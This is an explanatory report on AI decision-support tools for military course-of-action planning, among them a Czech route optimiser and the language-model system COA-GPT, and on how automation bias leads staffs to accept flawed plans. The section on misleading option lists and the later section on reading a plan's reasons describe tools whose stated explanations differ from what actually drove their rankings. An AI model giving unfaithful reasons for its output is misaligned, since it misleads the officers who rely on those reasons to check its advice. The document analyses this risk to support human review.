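# AI decision support for military mission planning and the risk of automation bias

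## Planning, recommendations and automation bias

Military planning turns a task from a higher headquarters into orders for the units below. A staff of officers responsible for areas such as intelligence, movement, supply and artillery prepares the commander's decision, in part by drawing up courses of action (COAs). A COA is a complete candidate plan for a mission that sets out who does what, where, when and with which means. Developers now offer armed forces software that generates COAs from intelligence, terrain and weather data, often several at once, ranked and with reasons for the ranking.

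Software of this kind is a decision-support system, which informs or advises a person who keeps the authority to decide and acts as the safeguard against bad advice. But psychologists studying automated aids in fields such as aviation and medicine have found that users often rely on the aid's advice instead of seeking and weighing information themselves, a tendency they call automation bias. A commander who relies on a bad plan in this way may approve it despite having the authority to reject it.

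Armies had planning procedures long before they had computers. *What about Military Decision-Making?* (D'Alessio, Aitella and colleagues, 2024) traces the American procedure to the Prussian General Staff of the late nineteenth century, through a US Army doctrine known since 1910. Despite this long history, research on military decision-making is still a small field. D'Alessio and colleagues searched two large databases of scientific publications for the years 1992 to 2023 and ended up with 106 articles on the subject. They used a single search phrase, so the true number is surely higher.

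### How a staff plans

The U.S. Army's *Staff Reference Guide Volume I* (2020) divides the military decision-making process, the Army's planning procedure, into seven steps: receipt of the mission, mission analysis, course of action (COA) development, COA analysis, COA comparison, COA approval and the production of orders. The headquarters is short of time throughout because the commander normally leaves subordinate units at least two-thirds of the available time for their own preparation.

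In mission analysis, the staff establishes what the order requires, what the enemy and terrain allow, and which facts and assumptions the plans will rest on. It must also work out what follows from those facts. In one Army example, a brigade (several thousand soldiers) has 200,000 gallons of fuel, enough for another 24 hours of manoeuvre, so the staff requests 400,000 more and sets a limit of advance in case the fuel does not arrive.

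Before anyone draws up a plan, the staff proposes criteria for comparing plans, and the commander approves them. The Army wants this done early to help remove a source of bias. A usable criterion needs a clear definition, a unit and a benchmark. One example is the number of hours the enemy needs to reach a given line, where the benchmark is three hours and longer is better. Criteria can also have weights, which commanders adjust based on their experience.

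Planners then develop the courses of action (COAs). They sketch the terrain, the enemy's expected plan and their own forces, decide which action will directly accomplish the mission, and assign forces to it first. They can use rules of thumb for force ratios, such as three attackers to one defender for a deliberate attack and one defender to three attackers for a deliberate defence. The U.S. Army calls such comparisons "subjective at best" and tells planners to adjust them for morale, leadership and the state of equipment. When the staff briefs its COAs, the commander may take one or more forward, change them, merge parts of them into a new one, or reject them all and have the staff start again.

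COA analysis usually means war-gaming. The staff gathers round a map and plays through each COA in turns of action, reaction and counteraction, with the intelligence officer playing the enemy. The Army's rules for the session are meant to guard against bias. Staff must not let a sense of what the commander wants influence the analysis, defend a COA because they wrote it, or settle on a conclusion and then gather facts for it. The Army allows a moderately trained staff 30 to 45 minutes to describe the starting positions, the same for the first turn, and 30 minutes for each further turn. Three COAs at one turn each would therefore take between three and four and a half hours. A headquarters may want a machine to do some of this work because it is so slow. In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, Gallitelli (2025) expects speed to be among the benefits of AI in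 planning.

After the war game the staff compares the surviving COAs against the criteria, commonly in a decision matrix, and the commander approves one.

In practice, staffs often depart from this process. Brender (2025), a retired major who taught the planning process, describes in *Risk-Decision Methodology* staffs used to producing the one course of action (COA) the commander has directed, "with two throwaways" for the sake of form. He considers this wasteful because a workable COA that is not chosen can still serve as a fallback or a believable deception. If staffs normally produce one real plan and two throwaways, a tool that generates five plans improves on that baseline only if more than one of them is workable.

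### The tests for a course of action

Army doctrine sets five tests for a course of action. Staffs are supposed to apply them throughout development and again during the war game, and to reject any course of action that fails even one.

| Test | Question the Army asks | What a planner needs in order to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible | Can the force do it with the resources available? | Correct figures for fuel, time, weapons and units |
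| Acceptable | Is it worth the cost or risk? | The commander's view of what the mission is worth |
| Suitable | Does it solve the problem, legally and ethically? | A sound reading of the mission and the law |
| Distinguishable | Does it differ significantly from the other COAs? | The rest of the list |
| Complete | Does it cover the critical aspects from start to finish? | A walk through the whole operation |

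The 2020 guide draws on an older manual. The U.S. Army's *Planning and Orders Production* (2022) has since replaced parts of that manual, but Brender still listed the same five tests as doctrine in July 2025.

Some criteria for judging a course of action (COA) are easier to calculate than others. Feasibility comes closest to being calculable, and it overlaps with what evaluators of planning software call viability, the judged ability of a plan to work within its limits of fuel, time, weapons and forces. A viable plan can still lose more lives than the objective is worth. Brender wants planners to list two to four of the gravest risks, weight them, measure how far each COA reduces them, and pick the COA with the least total risk. If artillery would silence the enemy's air defences for sixty minutes and a deception plan for thirty, artillery scores better on that criterion. He advises planners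 to leave out whatever they cannot count, such as public sentiment, and says the method does not deal with acceptability or completeness.

Gallitelli, a major in the Italian Army, distrusts this style of planning but does not dismiss it. He cites work on a database of 752 battles fought between 1904 and 1991 as support for using force ratios and casualty estimates. But he objects that morale, cohesion, surprise and the quality of leaders also decide battles and are hard to measure, so a staff that optimises what it can count will be confident about the wrong things. Software does not settle this old dispute, but it makes it more important, because a program that ranks COAs needs numbers, or something that works like numbers, for every criterion.

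### From displaying data to recommending a plan

Planning tools vary widely in how much they contribute. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up a ten-level scale in 1978, in a study of remotely controlled undersea vehicles, and Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens gave it its best-known form in 2000. At the lowest level, the computer offers no help with the decision. At the next three, it lists all the alternatives, narrows them to a few, and then suggests one. At the upper levels, the computer also carries out the decision, first only if a person approves, then unless a person vetoes it in time, and finally without asking. A decision-support system, as the term is used here, stays at the lower levels, where a person still has to choose.

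Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens also split the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. A designer can automate each to a different degree. A map that merges sensor reports into one picture of the enemy may automate the first two functions to a high degree without suggesting a plan. It can still influence the decision, because every plan the staff writes by hand will start from that picture.

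In planning, the level at which a tool lists every alternative hardly exists. A brigade can take a town in any number of ways, whereas a pilot who must divert has a finite number of airports within range. Any option list, meaning the set of candidate plans a tool displays, has therefore already been narrowed out of the staff's sight, even if the tool presents the plans unranked and in random order. A tool goes further when it makes a recommendation, which is an option it marks as the one to choose, by its place in a ranking or by words.

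### Bias, aversion and calibrated reliance

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. A person makes a commission error by following automated advice that is wrong, and an omission error by missing a problem or an alternative because the automation did not flag it. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) stress that automation bias goes beyond ordinary trust. A biased user monitors less than the tool's accuracy and the task's importance warrant, and in severe cases follows the tool against contradictory evidence.

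Algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, means rejecting correct automated advice because it comes from a machine. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own wrong judgement instead. A policy aimed only at making officers more sceptical of machines would not have prevented the shootdown.

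The goal is calibrated reliance, which means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. The possible outcomes fit in a small table.

| | The advice is right | The advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The person accepts it** | Correct acceptance | Commission error |
| **The person rejects it** | Lost good advice, possibly from algorithm aversion | Correct rejection |

The labels for the table's two bad cells need some care because neither error necessarily shows bias. An officer can check a wrong plan thoroughly and still miss the flaw, which is a commission error that involves little bias. An officer may also reject a correct plan for a reasonable but mistaken reason. To show that the machine is the cause, an experimenter has to compare people who receive its advice with people who receive the same advice from a human, as Kahn and colleagues did with military cadets.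 The table leaves out omission errors because a person cannot accept or reject advice that never came.

Kahn and colleagues argue that a person with strong automation bias must have little algorithm aversion, while a person without automation bias need not be averse. This seems right for general attitudes towards machines, but it does not carry over to error rates. The same staff could accept polished plans that contain a hidden mistake and reject sound plans that look unconventional. Evaluators therefore have to measure how often staff accept flawed plans separately from how often they reject sound ones.

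### Why the acceptance rate proves nothing by itself

Suppose a vendor reports that commanders accepted 91.5 per cent of a tool's recommendations. That could mean the tool is excellent, or that nobody was checking. A little algebra shows how wide the gap is. Let *a* be the chance that the advice is good, *c* the chance that the staff accepts good advice, *w* the chance that it accepts bad advice, and *s* the chance that the mission succeeds after the staff has rejected the advice and fallen back on a plan of its own. Then

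success = *a·c* + *a*(1 − *c*)*s* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *w*)*s*

Good plans that the staff accepts contribute *a·c* to the success rate, assuming for simplicity that they always succeed. When the staff rejects a plan, its own plan may still work, so rejected good plans contribute *a*(1 − *c*)*s* and rejected bad plans contribute (1 − *a*)(1 − *w*)*s*. Accepted bad plans fail and contribute nothing. The acceptance rate, by contrast, is *a·c* + (1 − *a*)*w*.

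In this invented example, the advice is good nine times in ten (*a* = 0.9), and the staff's own plans succeed six times in ten (*s* = 0.6).

| How the staff behaves | *c* | *w* | Acceptance rate | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% | 0.900 |
| Accepts most plans, regardless of quality | 0.915 | 0.915 | 91.5% | 0.875 |
| Catches four bad plans in ten | 0.95 | 0.60 | 91.5% | 0.906 |
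| Catches eight bad plans in ten | 0.95 | 0.20 | 87.5% | 0.930 |
| Never rejects a good plan, seldom accepts a bad one | 1.00 | 0.15 | 91.5% | 0.951 |

Three of these staffs have the same acceptance rate, but their success rates range from 87.5 to 95.1 per cent. The staff that catches eight bad plans in ten accepts fewer recommendations than the one that catches four in ten, and succeeds more often. Review by the staff with *w* = 0.6 achieves surprisingly little, as that staff succeeds 90.6 per cent of the time, against 90 per cent for a staff that accepts every recommendation.

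By the same arithmetic, making officers more suspicious of all recommendations can cancel the benefit of catching bad ones. Cutting *w* from 0.6 to 0.2 raises success by 2.4 percentage points. If the training that achieves this also makes officers warier of good plans, the gain disappears once *c* has fallen from 0.95 to about 0.88. This small fall in *c* is enough because the tool recommends nine good plans for every bad one. The case for rejecting recommendations is stronger when the tool is worse or the staff's own plans are nearly as good as the tool's.

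Making a tool more accurate can also increase automation bias. A 2016 research review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people make significantly more automation-bias errors with aids that are constantly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varies. If the tool improves from *a* = 0.9 to *a* = 0.95, for example, the staff might relax and *w* might rise from 0.2 to 0.6. Under the formula, success would still rise from 0.930 to 0.943, but the share of missions in which the staff carries out a bad plan from the machine would also rise, from 2 to 3 per cent. Whether that is a good trade depends on how bad those plans are, which the formula doesn't measure because it counts a missed deadline and a strike on a hospital each as one failure.

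It also simplifies in other ways. Good plans that are accepted sometimes fail in war, and *s* is unlikely to stay fixed. A staff that rejects a plan late has less time to write another, and it may also be out of practice. *Military Decision-Making Process* (Kuczynski, 2023) reports that observers at the Army's training centres consistently find that staffs do better when they have trained in the planning process beforehand, and a headquarters that lets software draft its plans will presumably train in it less. A more basic problem is that *c* and *w* stay unknown in a real operation, because nobody runs the plan that the commander turned down and so nobody learns whether it would have worked. Researchers can estimate them only in tasks where they know the right answer in advance, which is why most of the evidence on reliance comes from simulations.

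### Four ways an option list can mislead

When an AI system recommends a list of plans, whether a staff has any chance of noticing bad advice depends on what is wrong with it.

The simplest case is a list that ranks the wrong plan first, where staff can find a better plan by reading the whole list. Rankings depend heavily on weights. Suppose plan A scores 3 for speed and 1 for low casualties, and plan B scores 1 and 2. With equal weights, A wins by 4 to 3. If low casualties count three times as much as speed, B wins by 7 to 6. Doctrine gives the choice of weights to the commander, so a tool with preset weights can rank the wrong plan first even if its data are correct. An officer who follows that ranking makes a commission error, and the remedy is to check the scores and the weights.

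Reading the whole list does not help if all the plans share a false input. If the brigade in the earlier example has 120,000 gallons of fuel rather than 200,000, every plan on the list may be infeasible, yet each will pass the feasibility test because the staff checks it against the wrong figure. A war game that uses the same database will not expose the error either, and agreement among the plans may even look like confirmation. The Center for Army Lessons Learned, which publishes handbooks for staffs, warns that when a staff does not know the process well, early errors cause growing problems as planning continues. Gallitelli gives a worse example from Vietnam, where units deliberately exaggerated the number of enemy dead to please their superiors, and the Pentagon used those counts to measure the progress of the war. To catch this kind of error, someone has to check the input at its source,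 for example by asking the supply officer how much fuel there is.

Sometimes the software's list omits a good plan. Every plan listed may be workable and accurately described, while the best one, such as a crossing further upstream, is missing because the software never considered it. Officers who choose carefully from the list then commit an omission error, even though their choice looks sound on paper. The distinguishability test gives partial protection because it exposes five versions of the same frontal attack, but it cannot identify a missing plan. To notice one, the staff needs to have thought about the problem before seeing the list, or to have someone whose job is to propose alternatives. Under the Army's process, the commander can always create a new course of action or reject all those offered, but a busy commander with five finished plans on the screen has little reason to do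 either.

Finally, **the explanation may misstate the reasons**. An explanation is faithful if the reasons it gives are the ones that produced the output. Suppose the tool ranks a plan first because of its fuel consumption, but the explanation says the plan will surprise the enemy. An officer who doubts the surprise may reject a good plan on grounds that had no part in the ranking, and an officer who finds the surprise convincing may never check the fuel consumption. A fluent explanation can make this worse by making readers feel they have checked the plan. The staff can test a stated reason by changing the fact it depends on and running the tool again. If the explanation cites an undefended bridge, and the ranking stays the same after a planner puts an enemy battalion on that bridge, the bridge was probably not the reason.

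## How two planning systems produce options: a route optimiser and a language model

How a planning tool makes its plans determines what a staff can learn by rerunning it with one fact changed. Two research systems with published designs make plans in very different ways. The Tactical Decision Support System, which the University of Defence in Brno develops for the Czech Army, gives every patch of ground a penalty score and searches for the route with the lowest total. COA-GPT, from the US Army Research Laboratory, gives a written description of the mission to a language model, which writes the plan. A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next.

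### From map layers to a route

Work on the Czech system began in 2006, and its developers added a route-planning model in 2015. Nohel, Hradský and colleagues describe the model in *Utilizing the Maneuver Control System CZ in the Course of Wargaming Modelling* as a stack of map layers. Each layer divides the terrain into the same grid of cells and holds one number per cell. The base layer gives the time a particular type of vehicle needs to cross each cell, based on repeated speed measurements on each kind of surface. Four more layers adjust that time for slope, for rain and snow, for the enemy's positions, weapons and field of view, and for friendly units that could give covering fire. The model treats swamps as impassable, and lakes too unless the vehicle floats.

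The program combines the layers into one cost per cell:

cell cost = base time ÷ [slope × weather × min(1, enemy × support)]

A factor of 1 leaves the time unchanged, and a smaller factor raises the cost. In an invented example, a vehicle needs 10 seconds to cross a cell of dry, level ground. A slope factor of 0.8 and a weather factor of 0.5 raise that to 25 seconds. If the enemy factor is 0.25 and friendly support doubles it to 0.5, the cost rises to 50. The vehicle still crosses in about 25 seconds, so half of the cost is danger converted into time. Support can cancel a threat, but the "min" term prevents it from lowering the cost below what it would be with no enemy nearby.

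The program looks for the path with the smallest total. Nohel and colleagues use modified versions of two standard algorithms, Dijkstra and Floyd–Warshall. Dijkstra's algorithm starts at the unit's position and spreads outwards. At each step it selects the cell with the lowest total among those it has reached but not yet processed. It then adds the figure for moving to each neighbour, and keeps the lower total whenever two paths lead to the same cell. When it selects the target, no route with a lower total can exist, because every remaining path already has a total at least as high. In its standard form, the algorithm therefore finds the best route for the figures it receives, whether or not those figures are right.

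*Multi-Criteria Integer Programming Model for Route Planning in an Off-Road Combat Environment* (Betz, Herber and Niemann, 2026) sets up the same trade-off with different mathematics. It combines soil conditions with the risk of enemy engagement in a mixed-integer linear program. In such a program, the quantity to be minimised and the constraints are linear, and some variables must be whole numbers. A solver searches for the solution that makes this quantity as small as possible.

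### How a weight or a rain shower changes the ranking

An invented example with two routes is enough to show where such a ranking can go wrong. Let the cost of a route be

cost = time + λ × exposure

where exposure is the number of minutes within range of enemy weapons. The weight λ (lambda) is the delay, in minutes, that the commander would accept to avoid one minute in range. Route A runs across fields and takes 60 minutes, 20 of them in range. Route B follows a paved road and takes 80 minutes, 5 of them in range. The two cost the same when 60 + 20λ = 80 + 5λ, which gives λ = 4/3. Below that value A ranks first, and above it B does.

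Now let rain soften the fields, so that A takes 75 minutes while the road stays as fast as before.

| Conditions | Cost of A | Cost of B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, λ = 1 | 80 | 85 | A |
| Dry, λ = 4/3 | 86.7 | 86.7 | Tie |
| Dry, λ = 2 | 100 | 90 | B |
| Rain, λ = 1 | 95 | 85 | B |

With λ = 1, the rain reverses the ranking. If nobody has updated the weather layer, the screen still shows 80 for A and 85 for B and ranks A first, because the arithmetic is correct for the old weather data. The mistake may stay hidden even after the mission, because a column on route A still arrives five minutes earlier than it would have on route B. The column has spent 15 extra minutes in range to save five minutes, when the staff expected it to save 20.

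Outdated data of this kind is a realistic worry. Kozůbek, Flasar and Dumišinec write in *Military Factors Influencing Path Planning* that soil conditions and current weather, especially rainfall, greatly affect vehicle speed. In the Czech system, according to Nohel and colleagues, an operator enters the weather along with the tactical situation, so the layer is only as current as the last entry. A tool could help by displaying the margin between the two routes. At λ = 1, a five-minute delay on route A would make them score equally, and an officer who knew that would have a reason to ask about the mud.

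The Czech formula has no λ, but it still contains a weight on danger. If *t* is the time a cell takes after slope and weather, and *h* is the combined enemy and support term, the cost *t*/*h* equals *t* + *t*(1/*h* − 1), which is time plus a penalty for danger. When *h* is 0.5, a minute under that threat counts as much as two safe minutes. A commander who thinks it should count as much as five would have to change the scale of the enemy layer, which is harder to find than a weight on the screen. One advantage over the simple sum is that the penalty for danger also rises when rain slows a vehicle under fire. The example above kept route A's exposure at 20 minutes in the rain. If exposure had grown in proportion to the journey, to 25 minutes, route A's cost would have been 100 instead of 95.

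A single weight can also keep a good route off the list. Suppose a third route, C, takes 72 minutes, 14 of them in range. It is faster than B and less exposed than A. Its cost is 72 + 14λ, which is lower than A's only when λ exceeds 2 and lower than B's only when λ is below about 0.9, so no value of λ puts it first. A planner who produced options by trying one weight after another would find A and B but not C. But if the unit has to arrive within 75 minutes on a dry day, C is the best choice, since B is too slow and A spends six more minutes in range. An officer choosing between A and B would make an omission error even though the data had no faults. Software can avoid this by searching for the least exposed route within a time limit.

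### Attack routes

In 2019 the Czech developers added a module for planning attacks. *Systém řízení manévru jednotek CZ* (Nohel and Stodola, 2019) describes the four manoeuvres that a user can choose from. For a frontal attack, the program looks for the optimal route straight to the target. For an envelopment, an attack on the enemy's flank or near rear, it blocks out a circle between the two units so that the route has to go round. The circle's diameter equals the distance between the units, up to a maximum of one kilometre, the furthest that the developers expect small arms to keep the enemy pinned from the front. For a turning movement, the program blocks out a larger area, so the route goes wider and deeper. For an attack by fire, the route stops at the nearest edge of the zone from which the unit can see the target and shoot at it effectively. A staff can get several distinct options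 for one target, but the differences between them come from shapes that the developers fixed in advance.

The route model normally keeps units out of the enemy's field of fire. An assault has to enter that field to reach its target, so no route could count as both fast and safe if the calculation included the target's own weapons. Nohel and Stodola therefore leave those weapons out, assuming that friendly covering fire will reduce the danger. An officer who sees the fastest and safest route on the map may not realise that the software has treated the target as harmless. The calculation also stays the same if the covering unit is late.

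The module can also plan routes for up to three units, one after another. Once the first unit has a route, the program closes off 200 metres on either side of it over the last 1,000 metres before the target, then searches for the second unit's route outside that strip. The developers want to stop two units from using the same approach. But the order in which a planner enters the units can affect the result, because the first unit gets the best approach and the others get what is left, even if a different division would suit all three better.

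Nohel and colleagues propose using the module for both sides of a war game. They estimate that assessing the terrain and threats and playing the game by hand takes 6 to 12 hours. An experienced operator needs 10 to 20 minutes to enter the weather, unit positions and weapons data into the software, which then calculates each set of routes in seconds.

In the case study, nine companies of motorised infantry attack southwards along a corridor about six kilometres wide, through farmland and villages, while friendly units try to slow them until reinforcements arrive. The researchers compared the module's routes and times with results from MASA SWORD, a combat simulator, and concluded that the results from both programs supported the positions they had chosen for the forward security detachments. Agreement between two programs is weaker evidence than a test with vehicles driving the routes. The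 scenario also assumed three dry days beforehand, so it did not test how well the weather layer handles rain.

### Planning reconnaissance flights

The Czech system also plans reconnaissance by fleets of drones. The developers place waypoints, positions from which a drone looks down, and then divide them among the aircraft. Stodola, Drozd and colleagues (2019), in *Trajectory Optimization in a Cooperative Aerial Reconnaissance Model*, calculate the waypoint spacing from the camera's view. A drone at height *H* with a camera field of view of *α* sees a strip 2*H*·tan(*α*/2) wide. At 100 metres and 60 degrees, the strip is about 115 metres wide, so no point in the area may lie more than about 58 metres from a waypoint.

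The program looks for the smallest number of waypoints that meets this limit. For each number it tries, it arranges the waypoints by simulated annealing, which starts from a random arrangement and works towards a better one by making random changes, large at first and smaller later. A further step plans the flights, usually to make the longest one as short as possible.

The 2019 calculation assumed that the ground was flat. If a drone hovers at 100 metres and a 20-metre wall stands 40 metres to one side, the wall hides the 10 metres of ground behind it, but a flat-ground model counts that ground as searched. A commander who read that the drones had covered the whole area would be wrong about the places where an enemy would hide, and every flight plan offered would share the flat-ground assumption.

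A few months later, Stodola, Drozd and colleagues (2019) removed it in *Cooperative Unmanned Aerial System Reconnaissance in a Complex Urban Environment*. The revised program divides the area into small squares and checks whether any waypoint has a clear line of sight to the centre of each. The commander sets the minimum share of the area that the drones must see, and the program looks for the fewest waypoints that achieve it. It counts every square equally, so if the commander asks for 95 per cent, the missing 5 per cent could be an empty yard or the one alley that matters to the mission. The result also depends on the database of buildings, which may be out of date in a city under bombardment.

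In *Collective Perception Using UAVs* (Stodola, Drozd and colleagues, 2020), the developers also let the height of each waypoint vary. They describe a process in which the commander enters the requirements, the system plans the flights and presents them for confirmation, and the commander decides whether to launch, after which the drones can start at once. The software was then a trial version, validated only by simulation. The developers tested how well the search works, but not whether a commander with seconds to confirm a plan would notice what it leaves out.

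### What COA-GPT receives and what it writes

*COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) used two general-purpose OpenAI models, GPT-4-Turbo for text and GPT-4-Vision for text with images, rather than training a model for military planning. Everything specific to the mission went into the prompt, the text a model receives before it answers.

The doctrine in the prompt only lists six forms of manoeuvre (such as envelopment and frontal attack), four offensive tasks and three defensive tasks, with a sentence or two of comment. The model's mission is to move the friendly forces across a river from west to east over several bridges, destroy all hostile forces and seize an objective at given map coordinates. The map information names four bridges and gives the coordinates of their exits. A data file lists every friendly and enemy unit with its type and position. For the tests with images, the researchers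 added a satellite picture with the units drawn on it.

The model must give each friendly unit one command. It can send the unit to a point on the map, fighting any enemy on the way, or order it to engage a particular enemy unit. Goecks and Waytowich also supply a template for the answer, with a written overview first, then a name for the plan and the list of commands. The overview must describe the strategy and explain why the plan is feasible, acceptable, suitable and distinguishable, which are four of the Army's five tests. The rule that every friendly unit needs a command covers the fifth, completeness.

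Under Army doctrine, planners use those tests to reject plans, but COA-GPT's instructions only require the model to argue that its plan passes. The prompt contains no time limit and no figures for fuel, ammunition or speed, so the model cannot check its feasibility claims against data from the staff.

After reading the overview and seeing the commands as arrows on a map, a commander can ask for changes in ordinary language, and the model writes a new version. In the published design, the model offers several plans and the user picks one to refine. In the prompt they reproduce from their experiment, however, Goecks and Waytowich ask for a single plan, so the evaluation tested plans one at a time. It therefore provides little evidence about whether COA-GPT can produce a list of real alternatives.

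### The 2024 evaluation

Goecks and Waytowich tested the plans in StarCraft II, a commercial strategy game that Army researchers had adapted to a training scenario called Operation TigerClaw. Modified game units represent military ones; a "siege tank", for example, represents an Abrams tank. The friendly side has 16 units, nine of them armour, and the enemy has 17, most of them mechanised infantry. The game's built-in opponent moves the enemy units to fixed positions at the crossings, where they fire on anything that comes within range.

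A plan earns 10 points for each friendly unit that crosses a bridge and 10 for each enemy unit destroyed. It loses 10 for each friendly unit lost and 10 for each unit that retreats over a bridge. The researchers generated five plans for each version of COA-GPT and ran each plan ten times.

The researchers compared the results with those of a human expert, who played the scenario 15 times with mouse and keyboard, and with published scores for reinforcement-learning agents, programs that learn by trial and error from a score. The strongest of these agents had practised across 112,000 simulated battles on a series of tasks derived from a single human demonstration.

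| Who planned or played | Control during the battle | Result |
|---|---|---|
| COA-GPT, text only, no feedback | One command per unit at the start | Higher average score than every earlier AI method |
| COA-GPT with a map image, no feedback | One command per unit at the start | About level with the earlier AI methods |
| COA-GPT after human feedback | One command per unit at the start | Higher and steadier scores, with the best version 3.4% below the human average |
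| Reinforcement-learning agents | Continuous | Fewer friendly losses than COA-GPT |
| Human expert | Continuous | Highest average score, fewest friendly losses, most enemy losses |

This was a striking result in 2024 for a general-purpose model given three short passages of doctrine, and the model produced a plan in seconds. But COA-GPT lost more friendly units than any other method, even after feedback. Goecks and Waytowich suggest this may be because its units had to follow their first command for the whole battle, while the human and the other programs could react. That is plausible, but the experiment never let COA-GPT issue new commands, so the higher losses could also reflect weaker plans.

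The scoring also helps explain how a plan with heavy friendly losses can score well. Losing a friendly unit counts as much as destroying an enemy unit or crossing a bridge. A plan that loses four more units than another, but destroys two more enemy units and gets two more of its own across the river, earns the same score. The value given to a friendly loss is a weight, like λ, and a commander who values soldiers' lives more highly would rank the plans differently. The published list also has no points for taking the objective.

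The feedback results should be read more cautiously, because the feedback was itself close to a plan. Goecks and Waytowich gave every plan the same two pieces of feedback to keep the comparison consistent. The first told the model to make both aviation units engage the enemy's aviation unit. The second told it to send only the scout to one named bridge, split the other ground units into two groups and direct them at the two enemy artillery units. Scores rose because a person who knew the scenario supplied the main ideas and the model carried them out faithfully. That ability is useful in an assistant, but the results don't show that a commander would spot the weaknesses of an unfamiliar plan.

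The 50 runs per version also provide less evidence than 50 independent tests would. The game is mostly deterministic, and the researchers attribute the spread in scores to differences between the plans. Each average therefore effectively rests on five plans, tested in one scenario against an enemy that hardly manoeuvres.

### COA-GPT in the field in 2026

Two years later, COA-GPT had moved from a game to a large Army exercise. The Army Research Laboratory used it at Fort Irwin, California, from 17 to 29 July 2026 as part of Project Convergence Capstone 6, according to an Army release published on 29 July by DVIDS, the US military's news distribution service. The release describes Capstone 6 as the Army's largest experiment. The laboratory still calls COA-GPT an experimental platform.

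Leaders can now direct the system by drawing on a shared map. Amar Marathe, who manages the programme, says that conveying intent to machines across a scattered team is a major scientific challenge, and the laboratory hopes that drawing will cause fewer misunderstandings than text. Drawing could improve on the 2024 version, where the second round of feedback had to include a bridge's coordinates as text.

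Marathe also describes a modular design that lets researchers swap components without rebuilding the system. The scores from 2024 are therefore weak evidence of how the software at Fort Irwin performs, and a trial of one configuration would not establish how the next one behaves. The Army says the platform could cut planning from days or hours to seconds, but the release contains no figures on the quality of the plans, the number that soldiers rejected or the errors they missed. The laboratory plans to study how generative AI changes the duties of planning staffs and which mental skills planners will need most, both open questions that bear directly on automation bias.

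### Dividing the work into stages

COA-GPT makes the whole plan in one pass. Park, Shim and Kim (2026), in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, argue against relying on a single model and propose a chain of specialised ones that follows the steps of military planning. Park works at South Korea's defence ministry and Kim at its defence research agency. Their system is still a design, and they leave validating it to future work.

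A language model starts the chain by reading the order from headquarters and extracting the tasks, purpose and constraints. In parallel, other models build a picture of the battlefield. Simple rules and terrain analysis produce a map of roads, rivers, high ground and weather. A generative model then combines the enemy's known doctrine with sightings to estimate where the unseen enemy units are. For instance, if the enemy usually puts its artillery on the reverse slope of a hill, the model looks for a suitable hill. The map shows sighted units with solid lines and estimated ones with dashed lines.

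Next, the system generates several plans for friendly forces and tests them in a simulated war game against the most likely enemy plan. It compares them by probability of success, estimated losses and reliability, and recommends one. The commander keeps final authority. Park and colleagues want the interface to explain how the system predicted each outcome and in which phase of the battle a plan gains or loses its advantage.

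The main advantage of this design is that a person can check the output of each stage. An officer can compare the extracted tasks with the order, and an intelligence officer can dispute a dashed symbol on the map. COA-GPT works in a single pass and produces no such intermediate output. But in a staged design, an error in one stage can carry through to the later ones. If each of four stages were right 95 times in 100, independently of the others, all four would be right only about 81 times in 100. Park and colleagues warn that a faulty mission analysis makes flawed plans much more likely.

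The estimated enemy positions are the most sensitive input because every friendly plan on the list depends on them. A wrong guess about the artillery would affect all the options. Dashed lines on the map help distinguish inferred positions from observed ones, but a plan's probability of success looks the same either way. Testing plans only against the most likely enemy action adds to the risk, because a plan that does well against the expected attack may fail against a worse one. In their case study, Nohel and colleagues examined both the most likely and the most dangerous enemy actions.

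Park and colleagues also claim that current AI can generate all possible COAs if it has good data on routes, enemy positions and friendly forces. For the reasons given earlier, no list of options can be complete, and a staff that believed the claim would have little reason to look for a missing plan.

### Reading the reasons behind a plan

The numbers an optimiser uses to rank routes also explain the ranking. In the dry example with λ = 1, route A ranks first because it saves 20 minutes, while its 15 extra minutes in range add only 15 to the cost. A display that shows those two numbers explains the ranking faithfully, though the explanation can still be wrong about actual conditions, as it is when the weather layer is out of date. Users also need to be able to see the explanation. The Czech formula combines five layers into one number per cell, so a user who sees only the finished route cannot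 tell whether it avoids a valley because of mud or because of the enemy.

Although the reconnaissance planner is also an optimiser, its plans are harder to explain. A user can check how much ground a set of waypoints covers, but there is no particular reason for any one waypoint's position. The random search failed to find a better arrangement, and another run might have produced a different one.

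In COA-GPT, the same language model writes both the plan and the reasons for it. The template puts the overview first, so the model generates the claim that the plan is feasible before it generates any unit's commands. The overview can influence those commands, since a language model continues from its own earlier text. But the design does not force the commands to follow from the stated reasons, and the overview may omit whatever led the model to select one bridge over another.

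"Operation Multiple Bridges", a sample plan from Goecks and Waytowich, shows a simpler mismatch, between a plan's overview and its commands. The overview says the force will first secure crossings at several points and then concentrate its attack on the objective. In the simulation, each unit follows its first command until the battle ends or a new plan replaces the old one. A unit therefore cannot hold a bridge and later move on under the same plan, so any sequence comes only from differences in travel time. An officer can catch this mismatch by reading the commands, but an unfaithful reason is harder to catch because the commands may fit the overview perfectly.

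The 2024 evaluation does not show how often that happens, because Goecks and Waytowich measured points and casualties and did not test whether the overviews matched what drove the plans. A staff that wants to test this needs several runs before changing a fact and several after, because COA-GPT wrote different plans from the same prompt. A plan that switches bridges after a planner moves an enemy battalion may have switched by chance. If the model chooses the bridge in four runs out of five both before and after the change, the lack of defenders was probably not the reason. A route optimiser that uses an exact search needs only one rerun, because the same inputs give the same costs.

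Some developers try to make learned plans easier to read by restricting what the software can express. In *AI-Driven Course of Action Generation Using Neuro-symbolic Methods*, Harradon, Golan and colleagues (2024) build a reinforcement-learning system whose actions and observations come from a small, purpose-built language, and they report that this lets people interpret the plans it generates. An officer can then follow what each step does, but the steps don't show why the system chose that sequence over another.

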